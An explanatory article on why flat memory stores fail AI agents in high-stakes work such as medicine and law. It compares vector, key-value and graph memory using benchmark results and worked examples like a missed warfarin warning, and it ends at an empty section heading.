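# Why flat memory fails AI agents in high-stakes work, and what provenance tracking would add

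## How an agent stores and recalls facts in flat memory

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a search engine, a calendar or a patient database, over many turns and often across separate sessions. To carry facts from one session to the next, developers usually give it a collection of short notes stored outside the model. Software searches these notes and pastes the ones most likely to be relevant into the conversation. Many of these stores are flat memory, which holds separate facts or snippets without recording how they relate, where they came from or whether anyone has checked them. Flat memory is fine for remembering that someone is vegetarian, but critics argue that it is a poor basis for advice about drugs or court filings. They argue that agents should also record each fact's provenance, meaning where it came from, who asserted it, what it is based on and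 what it replaced.

### Why the memory sits outside the model

A language model retains nothing between calls. *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory by Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), calls this statelessness. Training fixes the model's internal numbers, and anything about a particular user must be in the text the model reads. That text has a maximum size, the context window, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words).

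*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind a popular memory product of the same name, argues that larger context windows only postpone the problem of fitting in a user's whole history. The windows it considered ranged from 128,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4 to at least 10 million for Google's Gemini, but months of conversation eventually outgrow any window. Long before that, if a user mentions being vegetarian and then spends hours on programming, the one important line is buried under thousands of tokens about code.

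Chhikara and colleagues tested their system, Mem0, on LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long two-person conversations averaging 26,000 tokens. Pasting in the full conversation for every question gave the best answers, which a judge model scored at about 73%, against 67% for Mem0's flat store. But one answer in twenty took longer than 17 seconds with the full text, compared with 1.44 seconds with the store, where the model had fewer than 1,800 tokens of retrieved notes to read. While the whole conversation fits in the model's context window, an outside store therefore gives up some accuracy to save a lot of time and tokens. Once the conversation outgrows the window, pasting in all of it is no longer possible.

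### Writing, storing, retrieving

*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for finding where memory systems fail, divides the work into three operations. The system first writes, compressing a finished exchange into whatever seems worth keeping. It then stores the result, which can mean adding a new record, merging it with an old one, overwriting the old one or doing nothing. When a new question arrives, it retrieves some records and inserts them into the prompt.

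Cherif (2026), in *AgentMemBench*, a comparison of five memory strategies, puts nearly the same cycle in symbols, with writing and storing as one step:

$$M_t = \text{Write}(M_{t-1}, u_t, a_t), \qquad C_t = \text{Read}(M_t, u_{t+1}), \qquad a_{t+1} \sim p(a \mid u_{t+1}, C_t)$$

Here $M$ is the store, $u$ the user's message, $a$ the agent's reply and $C$ the text of the few records retrieved. In the last expression, the reply depends on $C$ and not directly on $M$, so a fact that is stored but not retrieved has no effect on the reply.

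Garg and colleagues give examples of errors at each step. In writing, the system may shorten "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" to "allergic to peanuts", which loses the severity of the allergy. In storing, it may keep "Dan likes pizza" after Dan has said he now hates it, or reject "Dan likes burgers" as if it contradicted "Dan likes pizza". In retrieval, it may return a record that resembles the question but is irrelevant to it. The model can also reason badly from good records, which Garg and colleagues count as a failure of the model, not the memory.

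### Three kinds of flat store

The simplest kind of flat memory is a key-value store, which holds one value under each name. For example, `home_city` might hold `Austin`. When the user moves, the agent writes `Seattle` under the same name, which overwrites `Austin`. The agent retrieves a value by looking up its exact name, with no ranking, so the store suits facts with a settled name and a single current value. But the agent has to use the same name each time. If it files a penicillin reaction under `allergies` and later looks under `drug_reactions`, it won't find the reaction.

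A vector store does without names. An embedding model, a network that places texts of similar meaning close together, turns each snippet into a list of numbers, its embedding. Cherif used 384 numbers for each turn of conversation. (Confusingly, Cherif labels this design an "external key-value store"; in what follows the term means only the exact-lookup kind.) When a question comes in, the same model embeds the question, and the software compares it with the stored snippets by cosine similarity:

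$$\cos(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their direction affects the score. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means they are mostly unrelated. The software then returns the $k$ highest-scoring records, which is called top-k retrieval.

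This example uses invented notes, each with three invented numbers instead of 384. A clinic's assistant is asked, "What can Maria take for her headache?" The question's vector is (2, 1, 2), which has length 3. The first note below has the vector (4, 4, 7), which has length 9. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 8 + 4 + 14 = 26. Dividing 26 by 3 × 9 gives a similarity of 0.96.

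| Stored note | Vector | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Maria gets headaches after long shifts | (4, 4, 7) | 0.96 |
| Maria took ibuprofen for a headache in March | (2, 2, 1) | 0.89 |
| Kidney clinic: Maria must avoid ibuprofen | (2, 6, 3) | 0.76 |
| Maria parks on the third floor | (2, −2, 1) | 0.44 |

With $k = 2$, the assistant reads only the first two notes and may well suggest ibuprofen, because the warning ranks third and is left out of the prompt. Raising $k$ to 3 would include it here, but in a store with hundreds of notes about Maria, dozens could rank ahead of it. The formula doesn't account for who wrote a note, when they wrote it or whether it is true.

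The third design puts a language model in front of the vector store to decide what goes in. The model rewrites conversation into shorter facts, a process called consolidation. In Mem0's documentation, for example, "I prefer aisle seats" becomes "User prefers aisle seats", and "Let's use Postgres for this project" becomes "Project decision: use Postgres". In the 2025 version that Chhikara and colleagues describe, the model received the latest pair of messages, the ten before them and a running summary, and listed the facts worth keeping. For each candidate fact, the system fetched the ten most similar existing memories and asked the model to choose ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NOOP (no change), so a single decision by the model determined whether an old fact survived.

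The company has since moved away from that approach. Mem0's *Platform*, a guide for customers moving to the 2026 version, describes automatic writing that only adds records. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the store keeps both facts with their dates, and the ranking is supposed to put the current one higher. The ranking used to rely on cosine similarity alone, but it now also counts matching keywords and boosts records that mention the same people or places as the query. A search returns ten records by default.

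### What flat memory does well

Flat memory became common for good reasons. It lowers the cost of each query by using fewer tokens than the full text would. Mem0 (2026) reports that its current algorithm uses under 7,000 tokens per query on benchmarks where the full text takes 25,000 or more. That is the vendor's own figure, but it fits the saving in the 2025 paper. Flat memory is also simple to build. A developer can make a key-value store from a single database table, and a basic vector store needs only an embedding model and an index. The records are easy to inspect too, because a nurse or a paralegal can read through a list of plain sentences and correct it without training. That would be harder with a network of thousands of labelled links.

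Flat stores are also good at the most common job, returning a single fact that somebody stated. Cherif gives the example of a user who asks in the ninth session which book they had wanted to read in the first. An agent that keeps only the last 16 turns no longer has the answer, but one with a vector store finds the old turn and answers *Dune*. Over 200 LoCoMo questions, the vector store had the right turn among its top five results 57% of the time, compared with less than 1% for keeping only recent turns. The agent must also use the turn to answer correctly, and the small 7-billion-parameter model Cherif used gave answers that overlapped little with the reference answers even when the vector store supplied the context. But on questions about a single stated fact, Chhikara and colleagues found that their flat version slightly outscored their own graph memory, which records entities and the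 named relations between them.

### What many turns and high stakes add

A chatbot's mistake usually ends with the conversation, but a mistake saved to memory comes back whenever a later question resembles it. Suppose the clinic's assistant misreads a remark in January and writes "Maria tolerates ibuprofen". In March it drafts a pain plan from that note, and in May it summarizes the plan for a new doctor. If the system also saves what the agent itself writes, the store now holds three records that appear to agree, all based on one misreading. Mem0, for example, now keeps agent-generated facts and describes them as "stored with equal weight". Luo and colleagues point to research in which unchecked growth of memory made agents perform worse because errors spread through the store. They add that outdated knowledge tends to cause errors without warning, since a fact that is no longer true can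 still match the meaning of a question just as closely.

In high-stakes work, a mistake usually harms someone other than the user. Someone who gets a bad film recommendation sees it at once and can tell the assistant so. In a hospital or a law firm, the person at risk is usually the patient or the client, who may have no account with the assistant and no memory page to open. They see the prescription or the filing but not the January note, and the doctor or lawyer who could have caught the mistake may never have a reason to look.

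### The three complaints

Lupascu and Lupascu (2026) bring together three criticisms of flat memory in *ElephantBroker*, a March paper about their own open-source memory system. The first is that flat memory loses relations. Suppose an agent learns that "Alice manages the Berlin office" and later that the Berlin office handles European compliance. A vector store can hold both sentences, but it has no link from Alice to compliance. (A model that receives both can connect them itself, so the problem arises when only one is retrieved.) The second is that all retrieved memories count as equally trustworthy, whether they came from a verified tool result, an unconfirmed remark or a statement that someone has since replaced. The third is that retrieval ignores the agent's goals, so it can pass over a note that matters to the task in favor of one that merely sounds closer to the question, as happened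 with Maria's kidney warning.

The complaints about trust and goals are close to true by construction for a plain vector store, because the cosine formula includes neither. Lupascu and Lupascu also write that a medical assistant that recalls a contradictory drug interaction, or a legal research agent that can't tell verified precedent from conjecture, may cause "material harm". They didn't measure such harm, and the one work they cite for it is a general survey of hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements. Their own validation consists of more than 2,200 software tests, which show that the code behaves as designed. They describe the evaluation as "architectural rather than empirical", and they report no hallucination rates or task results. They also founded the company that makes ElephantBroker. None of this makes the complaints wrong, but other evidence is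 needed to show how often flat memory harms people and how much provenance would help.

### How the main assistants store memory in late 2026

Most people also no longer use a plain vector store. OpenAI and Anthropic have moved in opposite directions. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a flat list of saved items, but OpenAI concedes in *Dreaming* (June 2026) that such items "tend to go stale". A background process now rewrites a summary from past chats, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. The old list is still available as a legacy option. Claude's older memory was a summary refreshed every 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the current version saves separate topics during the chat, and users can read, edit and delete each one. Gemini keeps a list of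 items that the user adds, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. It also draws on past chats, and by March 2026 US subscribers to Google's paid AI plans could connect Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube.

Gemini's saved list and ChatGPT's legacy list are both flat. Claude's topics add a little structure by grouping related details under one heading. ChatGPT's summary is no longer a list, but it may be harder to trace because several conversations can contribute to one sentence. None of the three companies describes named links between facts or a label for facts that someone has verified. Mem0 has moved furthest from a flat list, because it now links records that mention the same entity, but these links only adjust the ranking of search results, and the results no longer list them.

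The assistants offer some traces of where a memory came from. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a Sources panel that can point to the chat, file or email behind a personalized answer, though it may not show every factor. When Claude searches past chats, it cites the originals. Gemini can label an answer as drawing on saved info, but Google warns that the label sometimes appears in error. These traces can also be lost, because in both ChatGPT and Claude a memory can remain after the user deletes the chat that would explain it. In company accounts, Anthropic does not let owners view or edit members' memories, and it does not log members' own edits.

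Both companies restrict their newer memory features for medical work. OpenAI turns its improved memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and tells customers not to enter patient information when using it. The agreement that US health-privacy law requires before a vendor handles such data also doesn't cover the feature. Anthropic doesn't offer its new memory to organizations with agreements under that law, and Claude doesn't save health topics unless the user opts in. An agent that keeps clinical facts for months is therefore more likely to be one that a hospital or software vendor built with its own choice of memory store.

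## Facts that have to be joined

Take again the agent that has stored "Alice manages the Berlin office" and "The Berlin office handles European compliance", and suppose someone asks, "Does Alice need to read the new EU privacy rules?" She probably does, but the agent needs both notes to work that out. The first note mentions Alice, so it is ranked against every other note about her, including the ones about her holidays and her broken laptop. The second mentions neither Alice nor privacy, so any note about EU privacy rules is likely to rank above it. The question doesn't contain "Berlin office", the phrase that connects the two notes.

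Researchers call this a multi-hop question, because answering it means going from one fact to another. An agent can sometimes answer it by searching twice. If the first search returns the note about Alice's job, the agent can then search for "Berlin office". But the first search has to pick that note out of everything stored about Alice, and the model has to detect that a second search is needed. A system that searches once per question must rely on the similarity scores alone.

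### What a single vector can return

A vector store encodes the whole question as one vector. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves that this limits which combinations of notes a search can return.

Take a store of $n$ notes, and suppose that for every possible group of $k$ notes, some question should return exactly that group. Each group then needs its own question vector. To be reliable, every note in the group should outscore every note outside it by a clear gap, written $2\gamma$. Question vectors that are close together give nearly the same scores, so vectors that return different groups must be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Now draw a ball of radius $\gamma$ around each question vector. None of the balls overlap, and because every vector has length 1, they all fit inside one ball of radius $1 + \gamma$. Comparing volumes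 shows how many can fit:

$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d$$

The left side is the number of possible groups, and $d$ is how many numbers each vector contains. With 1,000 notes, there are 499,500 possible pairs. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, the right side is $11^d$, and it first exceeds 499,500 when $d$ is 6.

An agent's memory can easily meet this bound. Returning any ten notes out of 10,000 requires at least 33 numbers per vector, and Cherif's vector store used 384. In practice, vectors need more than the minimum, but Weller and colleagues extrapolated from small tests that 512 numbers could be enough to return any pair among about 500,000 notes. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) later proved that, for groups of a fixed size, the vector length needed to get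 close to the best possible gap grows only with the logarithm of the number of notes.

Real embedding models do much worse than the geometry allows. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short texts about what people like. Each question, such as "Who likes apples?", has two right answers. Leading models struggled to find even 20% of the right answers in their top 100 results. They also failed on a version with only 46 texts, although 12 numbers per vector are enough for a collection that small and these models used at least 1,024. BM25, a standard way of ranking texts by shared keywords, came close to a perfect score on the full test. But on the small version it lost almost 90% of its score when the researchers swapped the key words for synonyms.

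Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, looked for the cause in 20 document collections, including LIMIT. For each test question, they computed a good question vector directly from the known right answers. On nearly every collection, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right documents. The vectors that real models computed from the question's wording rarely retrieved more than half. So a good vector usually exists, but it is hard to compute from the wording alone.

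Neither paper tests linking facts like the one about Berlin, but these should be even harder to retrieve. A vector that would return both notes about Alice's office may well exist, but the embedding model has to compute it from the question alone, without the stored information that Alice runs Berlin.

### When one fact changes another

Joining facts gets harder when one of them changes. *MEME* (2026), a benchmark from KAIST, the University of Tübingen and NAVER AI Lab, tests whether memory systems detect when a change to one fact affects others.

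The researchers drew two graphs by hand, one for personal life and one for software projects. An arrow from one fact to another means that the second depends on the first, and the arrows never form a loop. From these graphs they generated 100 episodes, 50 for each domain. A typical episode is about 35,000 tokens long. In it, a simulated user mentions facts and rules over four sessions and reports a change in a fifth, with unrelated chat in between. The names are invented, so a model can't answer from its training. The episodes yield 684 questions of six kinds.

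| Task | What the agent must do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Recall | Repeat a stored text, such as an error log, word for word | 0.62 |
| Aggregation | Combine facts from separate sessions, such as a hobby, a sport and a club | 0.23 |
| Tracking | List every value a fact has had, in order | 0.35 |
| Deletion | Stop reporting a fact after the user removes it | 0.17 |
| Cascade | Work out a fact's new value after something it depends on changes | 0.03 |
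| Absence | Recognize that a fact is now uncertain because something it depends on has changed | 0.02 |

For Cascade and Absence, nobody in the conversation states the right answer. The researchers compute it from the graph:

$$v^* = \begin{cases} \phi_v(p^*) & \text{if the user stated a rule for the new value} \\ \text{uncertain} & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the fact in question, $p$ is the fact it depends on, $\phi_v$ is the rule, and the asterisk marks a value after the change. One user bikes to work because they live in Zaravel Heights, and says they would take the subway if they moved. After they move, the right answer is "subway". If they had said only that their commute depends on where they live, the right answer would be "uncertain".

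The rule can also apply several times in a row. Another user says they will switch to yoga if their health condition changes, and will work out at a certain pool if their exercise changes. When their tendinitis heals, both the exercise and the place have to change.

A system that never stored the commute would get the "uncertain" question right by accident. To avoid rewarding this, *MEME* gives credit on Cascade, Absence and Deletion only if the system answers correctly both before and after the change. In a version with 128,000 tokens of unrelated chat, this rule lowered the vector store's Absence score from 0.63 to no more than 0.14. The higher score came largely from failing to find anything and replying that the answer was unknown.

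All six memory systems in the main test used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, wherever they needed a language model. The researchers also tested the same model with the full transcript and no memory system.

| System | What it stores | Aggregation | Cascade | Absence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-flat | One text file that the model edits | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
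| Full transcript | Nothing; the model reads everything | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Vector store | Chunks of conversation, searched by similarity | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Mem0 | Short facts extracted by the model | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| BM25 | Chunks of conversation, searched by keyword | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Karpathy Wiki | Articles compiled from daily logs | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
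| Graphiti | A graph of entities and relations | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Memory can't be the only cause of these failures. In the full-transcript row, the model had every fact in its context and still scored 0.03 on Cascade. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, scored 0.05 on Cascade and 0.34 on Absence with the same transcripts. The tasks are solvable, since gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.74 on Cascade when it received only the relevant facts, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.93.

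The prompt also contributed, because it told the model to answer with only the value. On 20 episodes, the researchers instead told it to look for dependency rules, check whether anything had changed and then answer. With the vector store, Cascade rose from 0.03 to 0.34 and Absence from 0.00 to 0.42. The new prompt gives away much of the solution, and it cut the vector store's Exact Recall from 0.95 to 0.55. But the gains suggest that the 3% is partly the result of a small model answering without reasoning first, and that agents that do reason first should do better.

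### From writing to answering

In one software episode, a change in the project should have replaced the name Hyunwoo Nam with James Lee. All six systems had stored the change, and all six answered "Hyunwoo Nam". *MEME* traces where each of them went wrong:

- Graphiti and BM25 searched their stores, but the change ranked too low to make the results.
- With MD-flat, the model read its whole file and copied out other lines.
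- The Karpathy Wiki had the change in a daily log, but the model answered from an article that still gave the old name.
- The vector store and Mem0 did retrieve the change, and the answering model gave the old name anyway.

The retrieval failures resemble the problem with Alice: "How do I get to work?" sounds like "I bike to work", but not much like "I've moved to Corenth Hills". For the vector store and BM25, going from 5 chunks to 40 never raised the Cascade score above 0.02. The researchers then examined cases where these two systems got the old value right but missed the new one. At 20 and 40 chunks, the results always included the rule. The change was missing in 55% of the Cascade failures, and in the other 45% the model had both facts but didn't combine them. This split is rough because there were only 22 such cases at each setting.

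Other simple fixes didn't work either. Removing all the unrelated chat left Cascade and Absence near zero, and so did using Claude Sonnet 4 to write the answers. Automatically improved prompts raised MD-flat's overall score from 0.27 to 0.52, but its Cascade score fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

Using a stronger model to manage the text file did help. On 20 episodes, with Sonnet 4 writing the answers, the researchers replaced gpt-4.1-mini with Claude Opus 4.7 as the model that edits and reads MD-flat's file. The Cascade score rose from 0.00 to 0.32 and the Absence score from 0.08 to 0.60. Opus had written each rule on its own line, beginning with the word "Contingency". When the tendinitis healed, Opus found the lines that depended on the user's health and wrote the new exercise and the new pool into the file. A later question about exercise could then match an up-to-date sentence, so the answering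 model didn't have to join separate facts. Where no rule gave a new value, Opus removed the old facts and added a note to ask the user.

This cost $1.52 per episode instead of $0.065, about 23 times as much. Opus also reworded and reorganized the file as it went, so Exact Recall fell from 0.95 to 0.60 and Tracking from 0.70 to 0.20.

Other models did less well with the same file. GLM-5.1 reached 0.13 on Cascade and 0.12 on Absence. GPT-5 scored 0.28 on Absence, but mostly by accident. It kept shrinking the file, and in one episode it deleted the user's commute along with 31 other entries, after which "I don't have that information" happened to be the right answer. (The credit rule doesn't catch this, because the system did know the commute before the change.)

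The researchers later repeated most of these runs three times, with Sonnet 4.6 writing the answers. Opus with the text file was still the best combination, averaging 0.38 on Cascade and 0.43 on Absence. The samples are small and Opus 4.7 is no longer the strongest model available, so agents in late 2026 may score higher.

### How graph memories work

Graph memory looks like the natural remedy. It would store Alice, the Berlin office and European compliance as points, called nodes, joined by links labelled "manages" and "handles". A search that starts from Alice could follow the links to compliance, even if the two sound nothing alike.

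*MEME*'s results cast some doubt on this idea. Graphiti, the only graph store in the test, scored 0.03 overall, compared with 0.33 for plain vector search and 0.42 for a single text file. It also used about 1.3 million language-model input tokens to process a 35,000-token episode.

Graphiti builds its graph by having a language model pick out the entities in each session, extract facts that link them and merge duplicates. Each link records when the fact became true and when it stopped being true. A search combines similarity, keywords and steps along the links, and returns ten results. The extraction prompt calls for paraphrasing, which explains why Exact Recall was close to zero. A rule such as "if I move, I'll take the subway" also doesn't fit easily into a link between two entities. Cascade didn't improve (it went from 0.03 to 0.00) when Graphiti used Opus 4.7, the model that had done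 well with the text file, because the extraction stripped out the conditional wording.

Still, 0.03 is so low that it may reflect this setup more than graphs in general. Zep, a commercial memory product built on Graphiti, answered 55% of questions correctly on the medium-length version of HaluMem, another memory benchmark, and Mem0 answered 53%. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures, citing the HaluMem paper.

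Cherif also found that a graph store retrieved the right session much less often than a vector store. On LoCoMo, the vector store's top five results included the right session 57% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the graph store. The gap was smaller on the two easier datasets, at 94% to 56% and 86% to 52%. But Cherif built the graph with spaCy, a lightweight language-processing library that missed many names and references in casual chat, and warns that a better extractor might improve the results.

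### MOSAIC in detail

MOSAIC, a system presented by Zhao and colleagues, is a more careful attempt. A language model extracts items from each turn of a conversation and sorts them into events, facts about a person, and relationships. Each item becomes a node with a short description, an embedding, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the time of its last update. MOSAIC links two nodes if they come up in the same stretch of dialogue or their similarity is above 0.4. It also keeps separate prerequisite links, which record that the agent should settle one question before asking another.

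To answer a question, MOSAIC first divides the graph into communities, clusters of nodes with many links to each other. It picks the community that best fits the question, finds the nodes in it that are most similar to the question, and follows their links to related nodes. The two notes about Berlin share the words "Berlin office", so they would probably be similar enough to be linked. A search that found the note about Alice's job could then reach the note about compliance. This works because MOSAIC compares notes with each other when it stores them, as well as with the question when it searches.

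MOSAIC also checks for contradictions before saving a new item. It retrieves the item's nearest neighbors and asks a language model whether any conflict with it. It can then update the old item, reject the new one or flag both for a person to review. In a test with 50 errors planted in medical guidelines, MOSAIC caught 33, and the best of six other systems caught 7. The check shares some of the weakness of similarity search because it compares a new item only with its nearest neighbors. Most of the logical contradictions it missed were between items far apart in the graph.

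On LoCoMo, MOSAIC answered 89% of questions correctly, compared with 62% for Mem0, the best earlier system Zhao and colleagues list. They credit the graph and point to multi-hop questions, where MOSAIC scored 82% and Mem0 51%. But MOSAIC's lead was almost as large on single-hop questions, at 93% to 67%, and these need only one fact, so following links can't explain much of that lead. MOSAIC ran on Qwen3.5-Plus, a model from February 2026, while the other systems' scores came from Mem0's 2025 paper, so a newer model could account for a good part of the gap. The paper includes no results for MOSAIC without the graph to compare with.

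### Did a graph make Mem0 worse?

The fairest test of a graph is the same system with and without one, and Mem0 has been through it. Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, report that Mem0's own evaluation found lower multi-hop accuracy after adding a graph. They take this as evidence that relations added after a system has already extracted its facts don't work well. The category scores that Zhao and colleagues reprint from the Mem0 paper do show a drop on multi-hop questions, but not across the board:

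| LoCoMo category | Mem0 | Mem0 with graph |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| Multi-hop | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Open-domain | 72.9% | 75.7% |
| Temporal | 55.5% | 58.1% |

The drop may also reflect very few questions. Zhao and colleagues count 282 multi-hop questions and calculate an overall score of 62% for Mem0, but Chhikara and colleagues had reported about 67%. If the number of temporal questions is the same, the category scores average to 67% only with 96 multi-hop, 282 single-hop and 841 open-domain questions. The two papers therefore seem to use these category names for different sets of questions. If so, the four-point drop amounts to about four questions, and the graph version scores slightly higher overall, at 68%. MOSAIC's 30-point lead on multi-hop questions may also be based on scores for different sets of questions.

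Adding a graph also made little difference to Mem0's accuracy on HaluMem. On the medium version, Mem0 answered 53% of questions correctly without the graph and 55% with it. On the long version, it answered 28% correctly without the graph and 32% with it. The claim that a graph hurt Mem0 is therefore true of one category but misleading in general.

Zhu and Wu themselves use a graph alongside a dated timeline of events and a set of curated documents. A separate agent searches each of the three, and the system combines the agents' answers. It scored 93.6% on LoCoMo, higher than MOSAIC, but the overall score doesn't show how much the graph contributed.

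### When structure helps

Links between facts add work but little benefit when a question asks about a single stated fact. They should help most when the question doesn't contain the name that connects the facts, as in the Berlin example, although a second search can sometimes connect them too. There is still little evidence that graphs beat flat stores on such questions, mainly because the highest-scoring systems also differ from their rivals in many other ways.

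The case for structure is stronger when facts depend on each other and change. A useful memory system records the dependency with its condition intact ("if I move, I'll take the subway") and acts on it when the change happens, before anyone asks. Opus did this in a plain text file, so the format seems to matter less than whether the rule is preserved. Opus also lost a lot of exact wording and history, so it would be sensible to keep the original conversation alongside the edited file.

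This is hard to justify for restaurant tips at 23 times the cost, but $1.52 per episode is cheap for a medication list. The default systems did very badly on *MEME*'s medical rules, such as switching drugs when a diagnosis changes, averaging 0.00 on Cascade and 0.03 on Absence.

The simulated users in *MEME* also helped the agent by stating which facts depended on which. *MEME* didn't test episodes that leave the dependency out. Real patients rarely mention that their painkiller will need a second look if their kidneys get worse, so the agent would have to supply that link from medical knowledge. The link is easier to capture when the agent draws the conclusion itself, because it can record a derivation link to the facts it relied on at the time.

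## Retrieval that ignores the task

Retrieval can fail even when the agent needs only one note. Suppose a user asks, "What can I take for a headache?" and a stored note reads "takes warfarin". Warfarin prevents blood clots, and taking it with ibuprofen or aspirin raises the risk of serious bleeding, so the agent needs this note before it answers. But the note doesn't mention headaches or painkillers, so a similarity search can easily leave it out, as it left out Maria's kidney warning.

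When a user asks how to get rid of a headache safely, the note "gets headaches after long drives" closely resembles the question but hardly affects the answer, while "takes warfarin" barely resembles it but matters a great deal. A note can also matter because it explains the problem. If the user gave up coffee on Monday and the headache began on Tuesday, caffeine withdrawal is a likely cause, yet "gave up coffee on Monday" doesn't resemble the question either. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives a similar example from software, in which an agent asked "Why did that crash?" needs a crash log from two sessions ago, which may look nothing like the question.

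### How ElephantBroker scores a note

ElephantBroker, the memory system built by Lupascu and Lupascu, tries to solve this by including the agent's goals in the ranking. Each retrieved note gets a score, which is a weighted sum of eleven terms:

$$\text{score}(m) = \sum_{i=1}^{11} w_i \, x_i(m)$$

Here $m$ is the note, $x_i$ is its value on one term and $w_i$ is that term's weight. Three of the terms measure relevance to the latest message, the current session's goals and goals that last across sessions. Five more favor notes that are recent, have proved useful before, have high confidence (which depends partly on whether anyone has verified them), have supporting evidence or haven't already gone into a summary. The last three penalize a note for repeating one already selected, contradicting one already selected or using many tokens.

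ElephantBroker measures a note's relevance to the latest message by cosine similarity. For session goals, it relies first on tags. When a language model extracts a new fact from the conversation, its prompt also lists the current goals, and the model marks the fact as directly relevant, indirectly relevant or irrelevant to each. A direct tag scores 1.0 and an indirect one 0.7. If no tag applies, the software uses the cosine similarity between the note and the text of the closest session goal. For standing goals, it uses cosine similarity alone.

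The weights depend on which of five profiles the developer chooses:

| Profile | Latest message | Session goals | Standing goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Research | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Managerial | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Worker | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Personal assistant | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

To fill the prompt, ElephantBroker sorts the notes by the parts of their scores that don't depend on other notes, then goes down the list once. If a note fits in the remaining token budget, the software applies penalties based on the notes already selected and includes the note if its final score is above zero. The budget is 12,000 tokens in the research profile and 8,000 in the others.

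### The warfarin note, scored twice

Suppose the session goal is "find a safe headache remedy", the standing goal is "protect the user's health" and the prompt has room for two notes. The values below are invented. The model has tagged only the warfarin note, as directly relevant to the session goal. The last column uses the personal-assistant weights and omits the other eight terms, treating them as equal for every note.

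| Stored note | Similarity to the message | Session goal | Standing goal | Score with goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets headaches after long drives | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| Took ibuprofen for a headache in March | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.40 |
| Takes warfarin | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.44 |
| Gave up coffee on Monday | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

If the agent ranks notes by similarity alone, it reads the first two and may well suggest ibuprofen again. Adding the goal terms gives the warfarin note a score of 1.0 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 1.44, so it replaces the ibuprofen note. The coffee note stays last because a goal term doesn't measure causal relevance.

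The margin is small, and a different profile can reverse the result. The warfarin note ranks first with the managerial weights, scoring 2.38, but drops back to third with the coding weights, scoring 1.98 against the ibuprofen note's 2.01.

The time since a note was last used can also reverse the ranking. In the personal-assistant profile, recency has a weight of 0.9 and halves every 30 days after a note's last use. If the agent used both headache notes yesterday, each gains about 0.88. A warfarin note last used 150 days ago gains 0.03, which puts it well behind them, although the user may take warfarin for life.

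### Tags written before the goal is known

The example also assumed that the agent already had a headache goal when it saved the warfarin note. Suppose the user had mentioned warfarin in January while planning a holiday. The agent's goals then would have concerned flights and hotels, so the model would have had no reason to tag the note for a headache in June. ElephantBroker runs nine maintenance steps while the agent is idle, including merging duplicates and archiving unused notes, but none of them revisits the tags.

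Without a tag, the software compares the note with the goal's text, and "find a safe headache remedy" is much like the original question. If the note's similarity to the goal is also 0.40, the warfarin note's score falls from 1.44 to 0.96 and the ibuprofen note returns to the prompt. A goal that mentioned the user's other medicines would match better, but whoever wrote it would already have to know what to look for. A standing goal such as "avoid drug interactions" could have existed in January, but ElephantBroker scores standing goals by similarity too.

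ElephantBroker also applies its goal terms late. It first runs five searches, using similarity, keywords, links between notes, old tool results and properties such as the person concerned. It then shortens the combined list using a blend of each note's search score and the words it shares with the question. Only the remaining notes get a goal score. Automatic recall is stricter, with a minimum similarity of 0.3 and a limit of ten notes. The goal terms can move a note up the list, but they can't bring back one that these earlier steps dropped.

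Rewarding notes for past usefulness creates another problem for warnings. To judge whether the agent used a note, ElephantBroker mostly looks for quoted or similar text in the reply, or for a related tool call. But a warning about warfarin can work by keeping ibuprofen out of the reply, which leaves little to detect. One check uses a language model to look for subtler influence and might catch this. If it doesn't, the note drops out of automatic recall after five appearances with no apparent use.

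ElephantBroker can avoid most of this by always including notes filed as constraints, whatever they score and even if they exceed the token budget. "Avoid ibuprofen" is clearly a constraint, but "Takes warfarin" is a plain fact, so the model would have to flag the danger when filing it. The research profile also turns constraints off, which would be a poor choice for an agent that advises on drugs. Still, always including a short list of the user's medicines and allergies is probably the most reliable fix for this example, because nobody has to predict the goal.

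### Does the 63% guarantee hold?

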